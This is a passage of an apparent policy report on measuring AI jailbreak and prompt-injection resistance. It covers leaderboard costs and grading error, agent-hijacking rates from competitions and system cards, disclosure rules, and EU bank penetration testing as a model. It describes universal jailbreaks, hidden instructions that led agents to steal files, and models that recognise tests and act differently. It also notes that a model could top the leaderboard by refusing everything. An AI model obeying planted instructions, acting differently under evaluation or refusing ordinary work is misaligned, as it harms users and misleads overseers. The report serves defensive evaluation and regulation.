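These costs depend on more than the number of jailbreaks found. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 as in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by the simple average Gemini was 4.8 times as expensive to break, because FAR.AI also spent more on testing it (the averages imply about $5,000, against $3,650 for Grok). In the attacker model, Gemini is only two to three times as expensive to break, depending on the field.

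The ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts. The models stayed in the same order when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions, but a cyber jailbreak of Gemini would cost about $6,200 instead of $581 if the attacker skipped the eight-request screen. The dollar amounts also cover only what the companies charge for using their models, not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit or the risk that a company notices thousands of weapons questions and bans the account.

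FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less careful. It puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, apparently a simple average, while the attacker model's estimate is $206. It also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field. But in the technical report, a jailbreak counts towards the $58 average if it is universal in just one field, and random search found none for biology.

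### What "none found" shows

The entries of "over $14,200" are lower bounds. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find it. The bound is the same in all twelve cells, even though companies charge different prices, so it can't show whether Claude's biology safeguards are better than Grok's.

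The rule of three gives a simpler bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations are. But there are 100 million possible combinations, so a model that passes this test could still be vulnerable to about 300,000 of them. The expert's 500 failed attempts add some reassurance but no statistical bound, because one person chose those combinations by judgment, not at random.

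### Grading error

Another AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers. To check it, FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

These rates make it possible to work backwards from a reported success rate to the true one. The expected reported rate is 0.764α + 0.023(1 − α), where α is the true rate, so

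α = (reported rate − 0.023) / 0.741.

| Reported rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 75% | 98% |

The two kinds of error cancel out at a reported rate of around 9%, and above that the grader understates the danger. The correction is uncertain because a sample of 600 gives imprecise estimates of the error rates. Across the 95% confidence intervals for those error rates, a reported 10% could mean a true rate from about 7% to 13%.

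The bottom row of the table matters most for the leaderboard. If the grader makes errors at its average rates, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% mark. In biology, the grader missed 20 of 60 real successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and usually fail to qualify. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, since the expert found ten universal ones for biology in the older Grok 4.3. Still, the clean biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are weaker evidence than they appear.

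The grader's true miss rate could be well above 23.6%. For the two models that gave way most often, the team chose about equal numbers of answers that the grader had marked as successes and as failures. People found real harmful help in 58 of the 206 marked as failures. Failures are far more common in a full test, so missed successes would make up a larger share of all real successes. The team also rechecked only the labels that disagreed with the grader, which could only improve the grader's score. Missed successes don't explain why Claude and GPT did so well, because a check of 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models found none.

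### When two success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates are comparable if they measure the same kind of thing and each measures it accurately. They compare breaking the first condition to judging a new drug by how many patients survive two years and the old drug by how many survive three. In one of their experiments, they asked a Llama 2 model each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times in plain words, with the randomness turned up. They got at least one success on 83% of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, so most of that method's apparent power may have come from repetition. (The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough.)

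The second condition can fail even when both tests use the same grader. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that graders often mistook a harmless type of answer from Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a grader's accuracy separately for each model and each kind of attack.

FAR.AI's comparison does well on both counts. All four models faced the same attacks and requests, and the grader missed similar shares of the successful attacks on Grok 4.3 (23.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%). The team ran the first stage with less reasoning for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than for the others, but extra reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference worked against these two models, which still did best. Except for Gemini, people checked the grader only on predecessors of the ranked models, which is a more serious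 weakness.

Results from different leaderboards are much harder to compare. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the network security vendor F5, gave GPT-5.5 a security score of only 65.35 in mid-2026, compared with 98.32 for Claude Haiku 4.5 in May. But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. The two tests' results are closer at the extremes, as F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August.

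Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the models released since July and reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The rates for chemical and biological weapons are 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't place these models in FAR.AI's ranking, because a model could fail on one attempt in twenty without having any jailbreak that works on three quarters of requests. If Gray Swan's grader raises false alarms about as often as FAR.AI's does, grading error alone may explain the gap between the two GPT models.

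### What the test leaves out

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks work best against the models that resist fixed attacks.

The test also covers only chat. No model had tools or worked as an agent, although an attacker planning a break-in would want a model that can run code. The test also includes only closed models, which customers reach through the developer's own service. Davies said in his talk that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise. Whitehead (2026) reported in December, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that they also fared worst in a comparison of how models behave as agents. NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated one open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards allowed it to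 help develop cyber exploits as an agent. Kimi K3 was less capable than the best US models, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while they completed 28.5.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The staff who labelled them weren't specialists and judged only whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess. Counting universal jailbreaks also treats them all as equally serious. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

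A model could also top this leaderboard by refusing everything. Claude Fable 5's filters blocked all the plain harmful requests, but FAR.AI didn't test how many harmless chemistry questions they would block. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) corrects for this by combining refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones of the same type.

### The Minimal Standard as a legal floor

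Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, no known or easily found combination of the listed attacks should reliably get a model to give usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI set the standard at a level achievable with defences that several developers already use and have described publicly. It suggests that governments could require the standard in public procurement.

Failing this standard is strong evidence of poor safeguards. For a model to fail through grading error alone, the grader would have to mistake at least 54 of 72 harmless answers for harmful ones. It made that mistake 2.3% of the time overall and 7.6% in chemistry, its worst field. A company whose model fails also can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet, because two of its competitors met it.

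Passing proves much less. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations, yet the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch. FAR.AI acknowledges this and describes the leaderboard as a floor that certifies nothing. A law that adopted the standard should treat a pass the same way, and should not shield a company from liability because it passed.

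Legislators would also have to replace words such as "reliably" with numbers. Under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests would not count, though it would still be very useful to a criminal. The number of combinations tested also matters. If one in a thousand combinations is universal against a model, a test of 1,000 will find at least one of them about 63% of the time, so two equally weak models could get opposite results by luck. Testing more combinations would make this less likely.

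The standard fits open-weight models badly. Most of the defences FAR.AI recommends, such as filters and monitors that watch a model's reasoning, run on the developer's servers, and anyone who downloads a model can leave them out. For this reason, Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without such filters. Many open-weight models would probably fail under the same rule, so a legislator would have to either accept that result or write a separate duty for them.

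### The full report and training to the test

FAR.AI published its method and results but redacted details that would help an attacker. Governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full report by stating who they are and what they want it for. Before publication, FAR.AI showed the full report to frontier companies so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses.

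*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for research papers, with a third level for evidence too dangerous to show even to confidential reviewers. Researchers could mention such evidence but could not rely on it to claim that a model is safe enough to release. A disclosure law could adopt that rule. It would also need someone other than the tester to settle disputes about access, since FAR.AI's arrangement lets FAR.AI decide who counts as an established researcher.

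Giving developers the full report helps them fix weaknesses, but it also lets them train against the test. Some have had earlier chances to learn FAR.AI's methods, because FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, according to AI Frontiers. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says it got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards while working with OpenAI, which fixed the problem before launch. OpenAI's good result in 2026 may partly reflect that experience.

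Training a model to pass the test is less of a problem when the test sets only a minimum standard. A developer that trains its model to resist all 67 techniques in any combination has met that standard. It becomes a problem when the developer learns to block only the particular combinations in the last test, or when customers and regulators treat the score as a measure of security in general. A fixed pass mark in law would make both more tempting.

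FAR.AI has some protection against developers training to its test, because it can draw new combinations for each round and it held some attacks back. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private and collects new attacks through public competitions, in which it has paid out more than $1 million. A regulator could go further by running two sets of attacks on every model, one that developers have seen and one that they haven't, and publishing both scores. If a model does much better on the attacks its developer has seen, the developer has probably trained to the test.

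## What companies publish about attacks on AI agents

FAR.AI's comparison covers only chat, where the worst outcome is a harmful answer. Prompt injection can also make an AI agent act against its user, and some developers now publish figures on how often these attacks succeed. But the figures depend so much on test conditions that a buyer who ignores those conditions could easily pick the less secure product.

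### What determined attackers find

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early demonstration of attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then among the most resistant to hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a public task set that Nasr and colleagues also used. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and attackers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks set aside for the test. The new attacks also worked in settings that hadn't been used to develop them, such as banking and travel, so real attackers may not need to know much about an agent's surroundings.

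CAISI also tried each attack 25 times, because an agent may respond differently to the same input. Across five malicious tasks, average success rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25. If every attack had a 57% chance per try, 25 tries would almost always include a success, so some attacks must have had almost no chance while others worked easily. The average also combined tasks that differed greatly in harm. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to send the stranger the user's five largest files, delete the originals and email the user a ransom demand. The file theft had a low success rate, but getting the agent to download and run a malicious script often worked, which can give an attacker access to everything else on the computer.

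In March and April 2025, Gray Swan held a much larger public competition, sponsored by the UK institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed at least once on every target behaviour. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for requests typed into the chat, so a company that tested only its chat window would greatly underestimate the danger to agents.

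The paper reports an overall success rate of 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. It counts successes per user session, and a session can contain several attempts, which probably explains the gap. Neither figure is wrong, but a company choosing one for its own report would have an incentive to use the lower one.

After the contest, the organisers picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them when tested with ten.

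*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition with a harder goal. Attackers usually also had to keep the agent's final message free of any sign that something had gone wrong, since that message is often all a user reads. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among only the attempts that participants submitted for judging, the overall rate was 12.8%. Attacks still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

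Participants could see the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That is fair given what the participants knew, but more skilled or persistent attackers might succeed more often. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

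The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds of Gray Swan's competition in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on complete commercial agents, including the software around the model.

### One system card in detail

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports five tests of prompt injection. Anthropic had already reported separate tests of coding, computer use and browser use in an earlier card. In computer use, the agent reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. "Safeguards" in the table means protections aimed specifically at prompt injection, such as a check for planted instructions in whatever the agent reads. Anthropic kept its general filters against cyber and biological misuse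 active in all the tests.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success rate, safeguards off / on | Scenarios broken, off / on | Comparable across companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tools and computer use | Fixed attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | Up to 15 | 0.1% at one attempt, 1.0% within 15 / not tested | Not given | Roughly |
| Coding | Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% / 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 | No, Claude models only |
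| Coding | Stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% / 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 | No, Claude models only |
| Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 | No, Claude models only |
| Browser | Anthropic's replay of attacks developed on an older Claude | 10 | 2.64% / 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 | No, Claude models only |

Only the first row allows a comparison with other companies. The best rival on the same attacks, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most others failed between 24% and 53%. Those gaps are large, but the attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also isn't sure what protections the rivals had, because it understands that Gray Swan tested them through their public services.

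The weakest surface differed between the tests. In the first test, most successful attacks were in computer use, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding. Against Shade, coding was by far the weakest surface, and attacks on computer use almost never succeeded. A company free to publish only one of these tests could therefore choose which surface looked safer.

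The strength of the attacker mattered even more. The older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts against Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, and the stronger version in 90.93%. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the older version but better against the stronger one. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic had listed resistance to prompt injection as the area of agent safety with the largest gains. Opus 5 may well have improved on its predecessor, but the claim gave readers little reason to expect that a better-trained attacker would succeed about nine times in ten. Even the stronger attacker wasn't adapted to Fable 5.1, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged.

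Much of the Fable 5.1 coding result comes from a different model, because Anthropic's system passes requests flagged by the cyber filter to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, including every successful attack. The attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 roughly nine times in ten. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but this is weaker evidence that Fable 5.1 resists attacks than it seems, since the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. The combined rate is the right one for customers, who get both models, but without the breakdown a researcher would draw the wrong conclusion about Fable 5.1.

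Comparisons over time are just as hard to interpret. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that attacks on computer use without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in the September card. With so few scenarios, 11 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 95%. The fall to 2 out of 14 for Fable 5.1 is still too large to be explained by chance, provided that Anthropic used similar scenarios and an equally strong attacker. In coding, the February card reported no successes in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, but by September the stronger Shade succeeded in most of its attempts against three newer Claude models. The attacker had probably improved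 much more than the models had deteriorated.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer can't compare this claim with Anthropic's percentages without a rate for each surface, the number of attempts, and details of the attacker and the safeguards.

### The case for publishing

Buyers have the clearest need for these figures. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how often attacks on a model succeeded and its score on hard science questions (r = −0.31), so a buyer can't assume the most capable model is the safest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that comparative results can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that many organisations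 delay or abandon agents because reliable security standards are lacking. Publishing these figures could therefore increase sales for developers whose models do well.

A single average for each model would be much less useful to buyers than separate results for each kind of work. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts, so a company that wants an agent for only one of these needs that figure. Buyers also need results with safeguards on. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 was far more resistant than Fable 5.1, with an attack success rate of 0.28% compared with 2.64%. With safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either model.

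Delay would also do buyers a lot of harm. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on September 1 and announced the next version on November 9, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the law had allowed a three-month delay, buyers would have received the figures after the model's successor was on sale. If companies sent results only to a regulator, buyers would get nothing unless the regulator published its own verdict.

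Publication may also push rival companies to improve. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve developers. The median score was 18%, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Public comparison makes it harder for a company to call a practice impossible when a competitor follows it. Stelling and colleagues also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects recruitment or relations with regulators.

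The evidence that this happens with prompt injection is weaker. VentureBeat's headline on the February card credited one AI developer with publishing such numbers, and by November Reflection's report on Beam also had a section on Gray Swan's tests. That could reflect pressure, or just Gray Swan's success in selling its services. Pressure isn't always enough, either, since Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. But any pressure depends on naming companies. An industry-wide average would remove it, and a confidential report would leave only the pressure the regulator was willing to apply.

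Outsiders can also check published claims. Gray Swan found that some runs in earlier Anthropic cards were labeled "without thinking" although the models had used extended reasoning. Anthropic disclosed the error and corrected the results. Because the cards stated the setting, readers could tell which comparisons the error affected.

Readers can't check much from percentages alone, however. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that developers typically report scores or selected examples but not enough material for anyone to rerun the test. It would help if developers gave regulators and qualified reviewers a fuller version, much as FAR.AI gives its full report to a restricted group. Independent researchers who try to reproduce a result on a live product would also need legal protection.

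### The case against publishing

Attackers can find the weakest products without a system card, which weakens the objection that publishing success rates would lead criminals to them. A hundred attempts like those in the 2026 competition would cost very little and would produce eight or nine successes against a model with an 8.5% success rate, but probably none against one with a 0.5% rate.

Publishing the text of a successful attack is much more dangerous than publishing the success rate. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model when Dziemian and colleagues replayed them. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The team therefore gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave everything to the UK institute and CAISI. It published only 95 attacks,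 all against the open-weight model Qwen, and none of them worked on a closed model. A disclosure law could divide access to attacks in the same way.

Very detailed attack success rates could still help attackers. If a company reported that its agent nearly always obeyed instructions hidden in refund requests, criminals would know where to start. Companies can avoid this by publishing rates grouped by attack surface and giving the results for each scenario only to the regulator. It also makes sense to let a developer delay disclosing a particular attack until it has blocked it, as long as there is a deadline. The overall rate shouldn't wait for a fix, because every model tested so far has been somewhat vulnerable, and a company that could wait for a complete fix might never publish.

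A more serious problem is that developers can game the tests. A developer can pick a weak attacker, easy scenarios or a flattering way of counting, and it can train the model on the scenarios beforehand. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training and test material overlapped. Aggregate figures make gaming easier because readers can't see what went into the average, and delay doesn't prevent it. Giving the regulator the full record helps, since its staff could ask why a company had used last year's version of Shade. An outside test with new scenarios in each round would help more.

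The hardest objection to answer is that publication punishes thorough testing. Anthropic could have reported only Opus 5's 2.68% from the older version of Shade, but it also published 90.93% for the same model from a harder test. A careless journalist could compare that figure with Gemini's 9.2% from the easier test and conclude that Claude was less secure.

Entering a competition can similarly put a developer at a disadvantage. Participants tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't included. Anthropic therefore excludes the targeted models from its comparison. If a law required all developers to publish benchmark scores without this exclusion, they would have a good reason to keep their models out of competitions.

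Publishing results in aggregate or after a delay would still make careful companies look worse. Letting companies send the results of their hardest tests only to the regulator would remove that disadvantage, but buyers would lose the most informative results. It would be better for an outside body to run one common test on every frontier model and publish the scores. Developers would report any harder tests separately, and the law would punish them for leaving out a test but not for a high attack success rate. Thorough companies might still get some bad press, but journalists could use the common test to compare models fairly.

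### The fields of a disclosure form

Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers who make safety claims about frontier models to attach a "claim inventory". For each claim, the inventory gives the scope, the material needed to evaluate it, how much of that material is public, and the sources of uncertainty, such as later changes to the model. It is designed to fit STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting AI evaluations transparently. Vishwarupe and colleagues also separate descriptive claims, such as "attacks succeeded in 2% of attempts", from normative ones, such as "the safeguards are adequate for release". A developer that makes a normative claim should show how the test results support it.

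Reports on agents need some additional fields, including one for whether the model noticed the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this influence a choice. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. The audit didn't test prompt injection, but an agent that suspects it is being tested might ignore a planted instruction that it would follow in real use.

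| Field | What the developer enters | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact claim and the decision it supports | Public |
| System | Model version, reasoning setting, safeguards on or off, share of requests passed to another model | Public |
| Scenarios | Surface, number, method of selection, harm the attacker aims for | Public by surface, regulator by scenario |
| Attacker | Knowledge, working hours and computing; whether the attacks changed in response to this model | Public |
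| Results | Attempts, successes and scenarios broken, at several stated numbers of attempts | Public by surface, regulator by scenario |
| Grading | Definition of success, including whether the attack had to stay hidden; the grader's error rates | Public |
| Prior exposure | Any training on the same scenarios or attacks | Public |
| Test awareness | How often the model seemed to recognise a test, and the effect on results | Public |
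| Cost of safeguards | Share of ordinary tasks completed with safeguards on and off | Public |
| Tester | Who ran and paid for the test, limits on access, right to publish | Public |
| Attack text | Every successful attack | Regulator and affected developers |
| Withheld material | What is missing, the reason, and the date of release if there is one | Public |

Developers already have most of this information, because they can't calculate a success rate without it. The fields on test awareness and grading error would take new work. Regulators would also need the power to challenge the last field, since a company could label an embarrassing result as dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a confidential panel check whether withheld material is too sensitive to publish. A regulator that receives the full results could do the same for a sample of forms each year.

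## Attack tests that European law requires of banks

AI developers voluntarily ran or commissioned most of the tests described so far. Large banks in the European Union, by contrast, must regularly let skilled attackers try to break into their working computer systems, under a plan that a public authority has approved.

Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on computer security in finance that has applied since January 2025, requires "threat-led penetration testing". An ordinary penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, often one system in isolation. A threat-led test imitates the criminals or spies most likely to target a particular firm, and the testers may deceive its staff as well as attack its machines. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a technical standard, sets the detailed rules.

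These tests are older than the law. Britain's version, CBEST, began in 2014. The Dutch central bank, DNB, developed its own in 2016, according to DNB's *Threat Intelligence Based Ethical Red teaming (TIBER)*, and the European Central Bank (ECB) published a common framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is now a handbook for meeting the legal requirements, though only the Act and the standard are binding.

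### Selection and preparation

Financial authorities decide which firms to test. By default, they must include systemically important banks, the largest insurers and trading venues, the institutions that settle and guarantee securities trades, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test, and it can add others, such as crypto companies.

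Selected firms must undergo an attack test at least every three years, unless the authority asks for a different interval. The ECB gives cost as the reason for not testing more often. Firms must also run ordinary tests at least once a year on all systems that support their critical functions, such as payments.

A threat-led test starts with a letter from the authority. The firm then forms a small control team to manage the test. The employees who defend the firm's network, known as the blue team, don't know about the test, and everyone who does know uses a code name for it. Within six months, the firm must list its critical functions and explain which ones the test will cover. Its board and the authority must both approve the choice.

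Next, an outside intelligence company spends about four weeks studying the firm as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, lookalike web addresses and revealing posts by employees, and works out which groups have a motive to attack. It then proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. Together, the scenarios must cover interrupting a service, corrupting data and stealing confidential information. One may involve a threat that doesn't exist yet.

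The testers turn the scenarios into a plan that states whom they will imitate, which systems they will try to reach and which techniques they may not use. The authority must approve both the intelligence report and the plan before the attack begins.

### The attack

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and targets the live systems the firm uses to serve customers. The testers report every week to the control team and the authority's test managers. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can still test the inner defences. The testers' final report must list any such help.

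If an employee notices the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test, and the test managers decide whether to accept it. Secrecy matters because defenders who expect an attack are more alert than usual. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the banks the ECB supervises directly, a bank can lose official recognition of its test if secrecy is breached.

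Attacking live systems can crash them or destroy data, so the testers must have insurance. Afterwards, they must remove any malicious software they installed and delete any passwords they stole. The head of the control team can suspend the attack if it threatens serious disruption.

### Replay, repair and attestation

After the attack, the control team tells the blue team what happened. The testers write a report, and the blue team writes its own, listing the steps it detected and the log entries that prove it. The two sides then replay the attack together and explore weaknesses that the testers didn't have time to pursue.

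The firm sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed fix, the staff responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. The ECB's supervisors assess the plans of the banks they oversee. DORA also requires firms to have procedures for fixing every problem their tests reveal and checking that the fixes work, but the testing rules set no common deadline for repairs.

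Finally, the authority issues an attestation, a certificate that the firm carried out the test as the law requires. It must state the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and whether the firm used its own staff as testers. It need not state whether the attack succeeded, so a bank can receive an attestation even if the attackers reached every target. The authority can refuse one if the bank's defenders knew about the test, even if they kept the attackers out of every target. *TIBER-EU*, an introduction by the Dutch and German central banks (DNB and Bundesbank), explains that nobody passes or fails, because the aim is to learn.

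| Stage | Time | Authority's role |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months to submit the scope | Approves the scope, checks the testers' qualifications |
| Intelligence | About 4 weeks | Approves the report |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Approves the plan, receives weekly updates |
| Reports and replay | Up to 10 weeks | Checks both sides' reports |
| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks after that check | Approves the summary, issues the attestation |

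A firm that ran the shortest permitted attack and used all the time allowed for everything else would need about 60 weeks, plus the time the authority took to give its approvals.

### Who attacks and who sees the results

The firm chooses and pays the testers, but the authority can block any who don't meet the legal criteria. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such work, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references. A firm may depart from these criteria in exceptional circumstances if it deals with the added risk.

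The banks that the ECB supervises directly must use outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff if the authority agrees and finds that the firm has enough resources and no conflict of interest. These staff must have worked for the firm, or for a technology supplier in the same group, for at least a year. The intelligence company must still come from outside. Every third test must use outside testers, so a firm on a three-year cycle could go nine years between tests run by outsiders.

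Few people see the results. The firm's management, the testers, the defenders, the authority and the firm's supervisors get the reports they need. If the authority asks, the firm leaves out details that would help an attacker. DNB's *TIBER-NL Test Summary*, a template for Dutch firms, also leaves details of weaknesses out of the summary. Firms can share lessons anonymously with other participants, but the testing rules don't require them to tell customers or the public anything.

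When a bank operates in several EU countries, authorities in the other countries can observe the test or assign their own test manager. Observers receive the summary, the repair plan and the attestation. Authorities can use the attestation to recognise each other's tests, so the bank doesn't have to undergo the same attack in every country.

### What the tests have found

The most useful public figures come from Britain. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms hadn't installed security updates, some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Poorly tuned alarms let attackers go unnoticed early on, and poorly separated networks made it easier for them to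 reach sensitive systems.

In self-assessments of how well they gathered and used intelligence about attackers, the firms had scored themselves above the targets in all four areas. A firm can have good intelligence and still fail to install an update, so these results are consistent, but they are a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone.

The regulators didn't publish how many tactics failed, so the count of 469 can't be turned into a success rate. They also didn't report how many firms lost control of a critical function, and a few very weak firms could account for much of the total. FIN.'s *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* (2024) describes gaps in basic defences in the previous year's tests too. That suggests the industry has been slow to learn, although the two rounds may have covered different firms. Finding out whether the tests prevent real break-ins would require comparing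 tested firms with similar untested ones.

Comparable figures from the EU's mandatory tests may take a while, since the technical standard came into force only in July 2025. British regulators were also slow to publish, sharing CBEST results only with participating firms until 2023, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish the lessons without naming the firms.

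### What AI rules could borrow

The most valuable feature of the bank tests to copy for AI is the authority's approval of the attack plan. AI developers currently choose their own attackers, and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 showed that this choice can change the attack success rate from under 3% to over 90%. A regulator that had to approve the plan could require the stronger attacker before anyone knew the result. An outside intelligence company could write the scenarios, including one for a kind of misuse that nobody has seen yet.

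This wouldn't necessarily take a large agency. In *Rob Wassink DNB on cyber testing*, an interview by the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars), a member of DNB's testing team says the team has only nine people and relies on experts at the tested institutions. An AI regulator would still need enough expertise of its own to recognise a weak plan.

Leg-ups would also be useful. If a filter stopped every jailbreak, the developer could switch it off for the testers and let them attack the model directly. The report would then show how much protection would remain if someone later found a way past the filter.

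A secret test of a live service, known to only a few managers, could measure how quickly a developer normally notices an attacker and responds. Anthropic's public challenge couldn't measure this with its filters frozen. The testers would need strict rules for handling any dangerous answers they obtained, much as banks' testers must delete stolen passwords. Keeping the test secret from staff might not be enough, because the model could also detect it. Live tests can only happen after release, so developers would need to test beforehand whether a model gives usable help with biological weapons.

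AI developers should also have a duty to repair the weaknesses that tests find. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, and it advises firms to check that repairs reduce their exposure. Likewise, blocking known jailbreaks, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, may leave similar ones working. A repair plan for AI should therefore include new attacks by people who try to get around the fix. It should also have a legal deadline, which the rules for banks lack.

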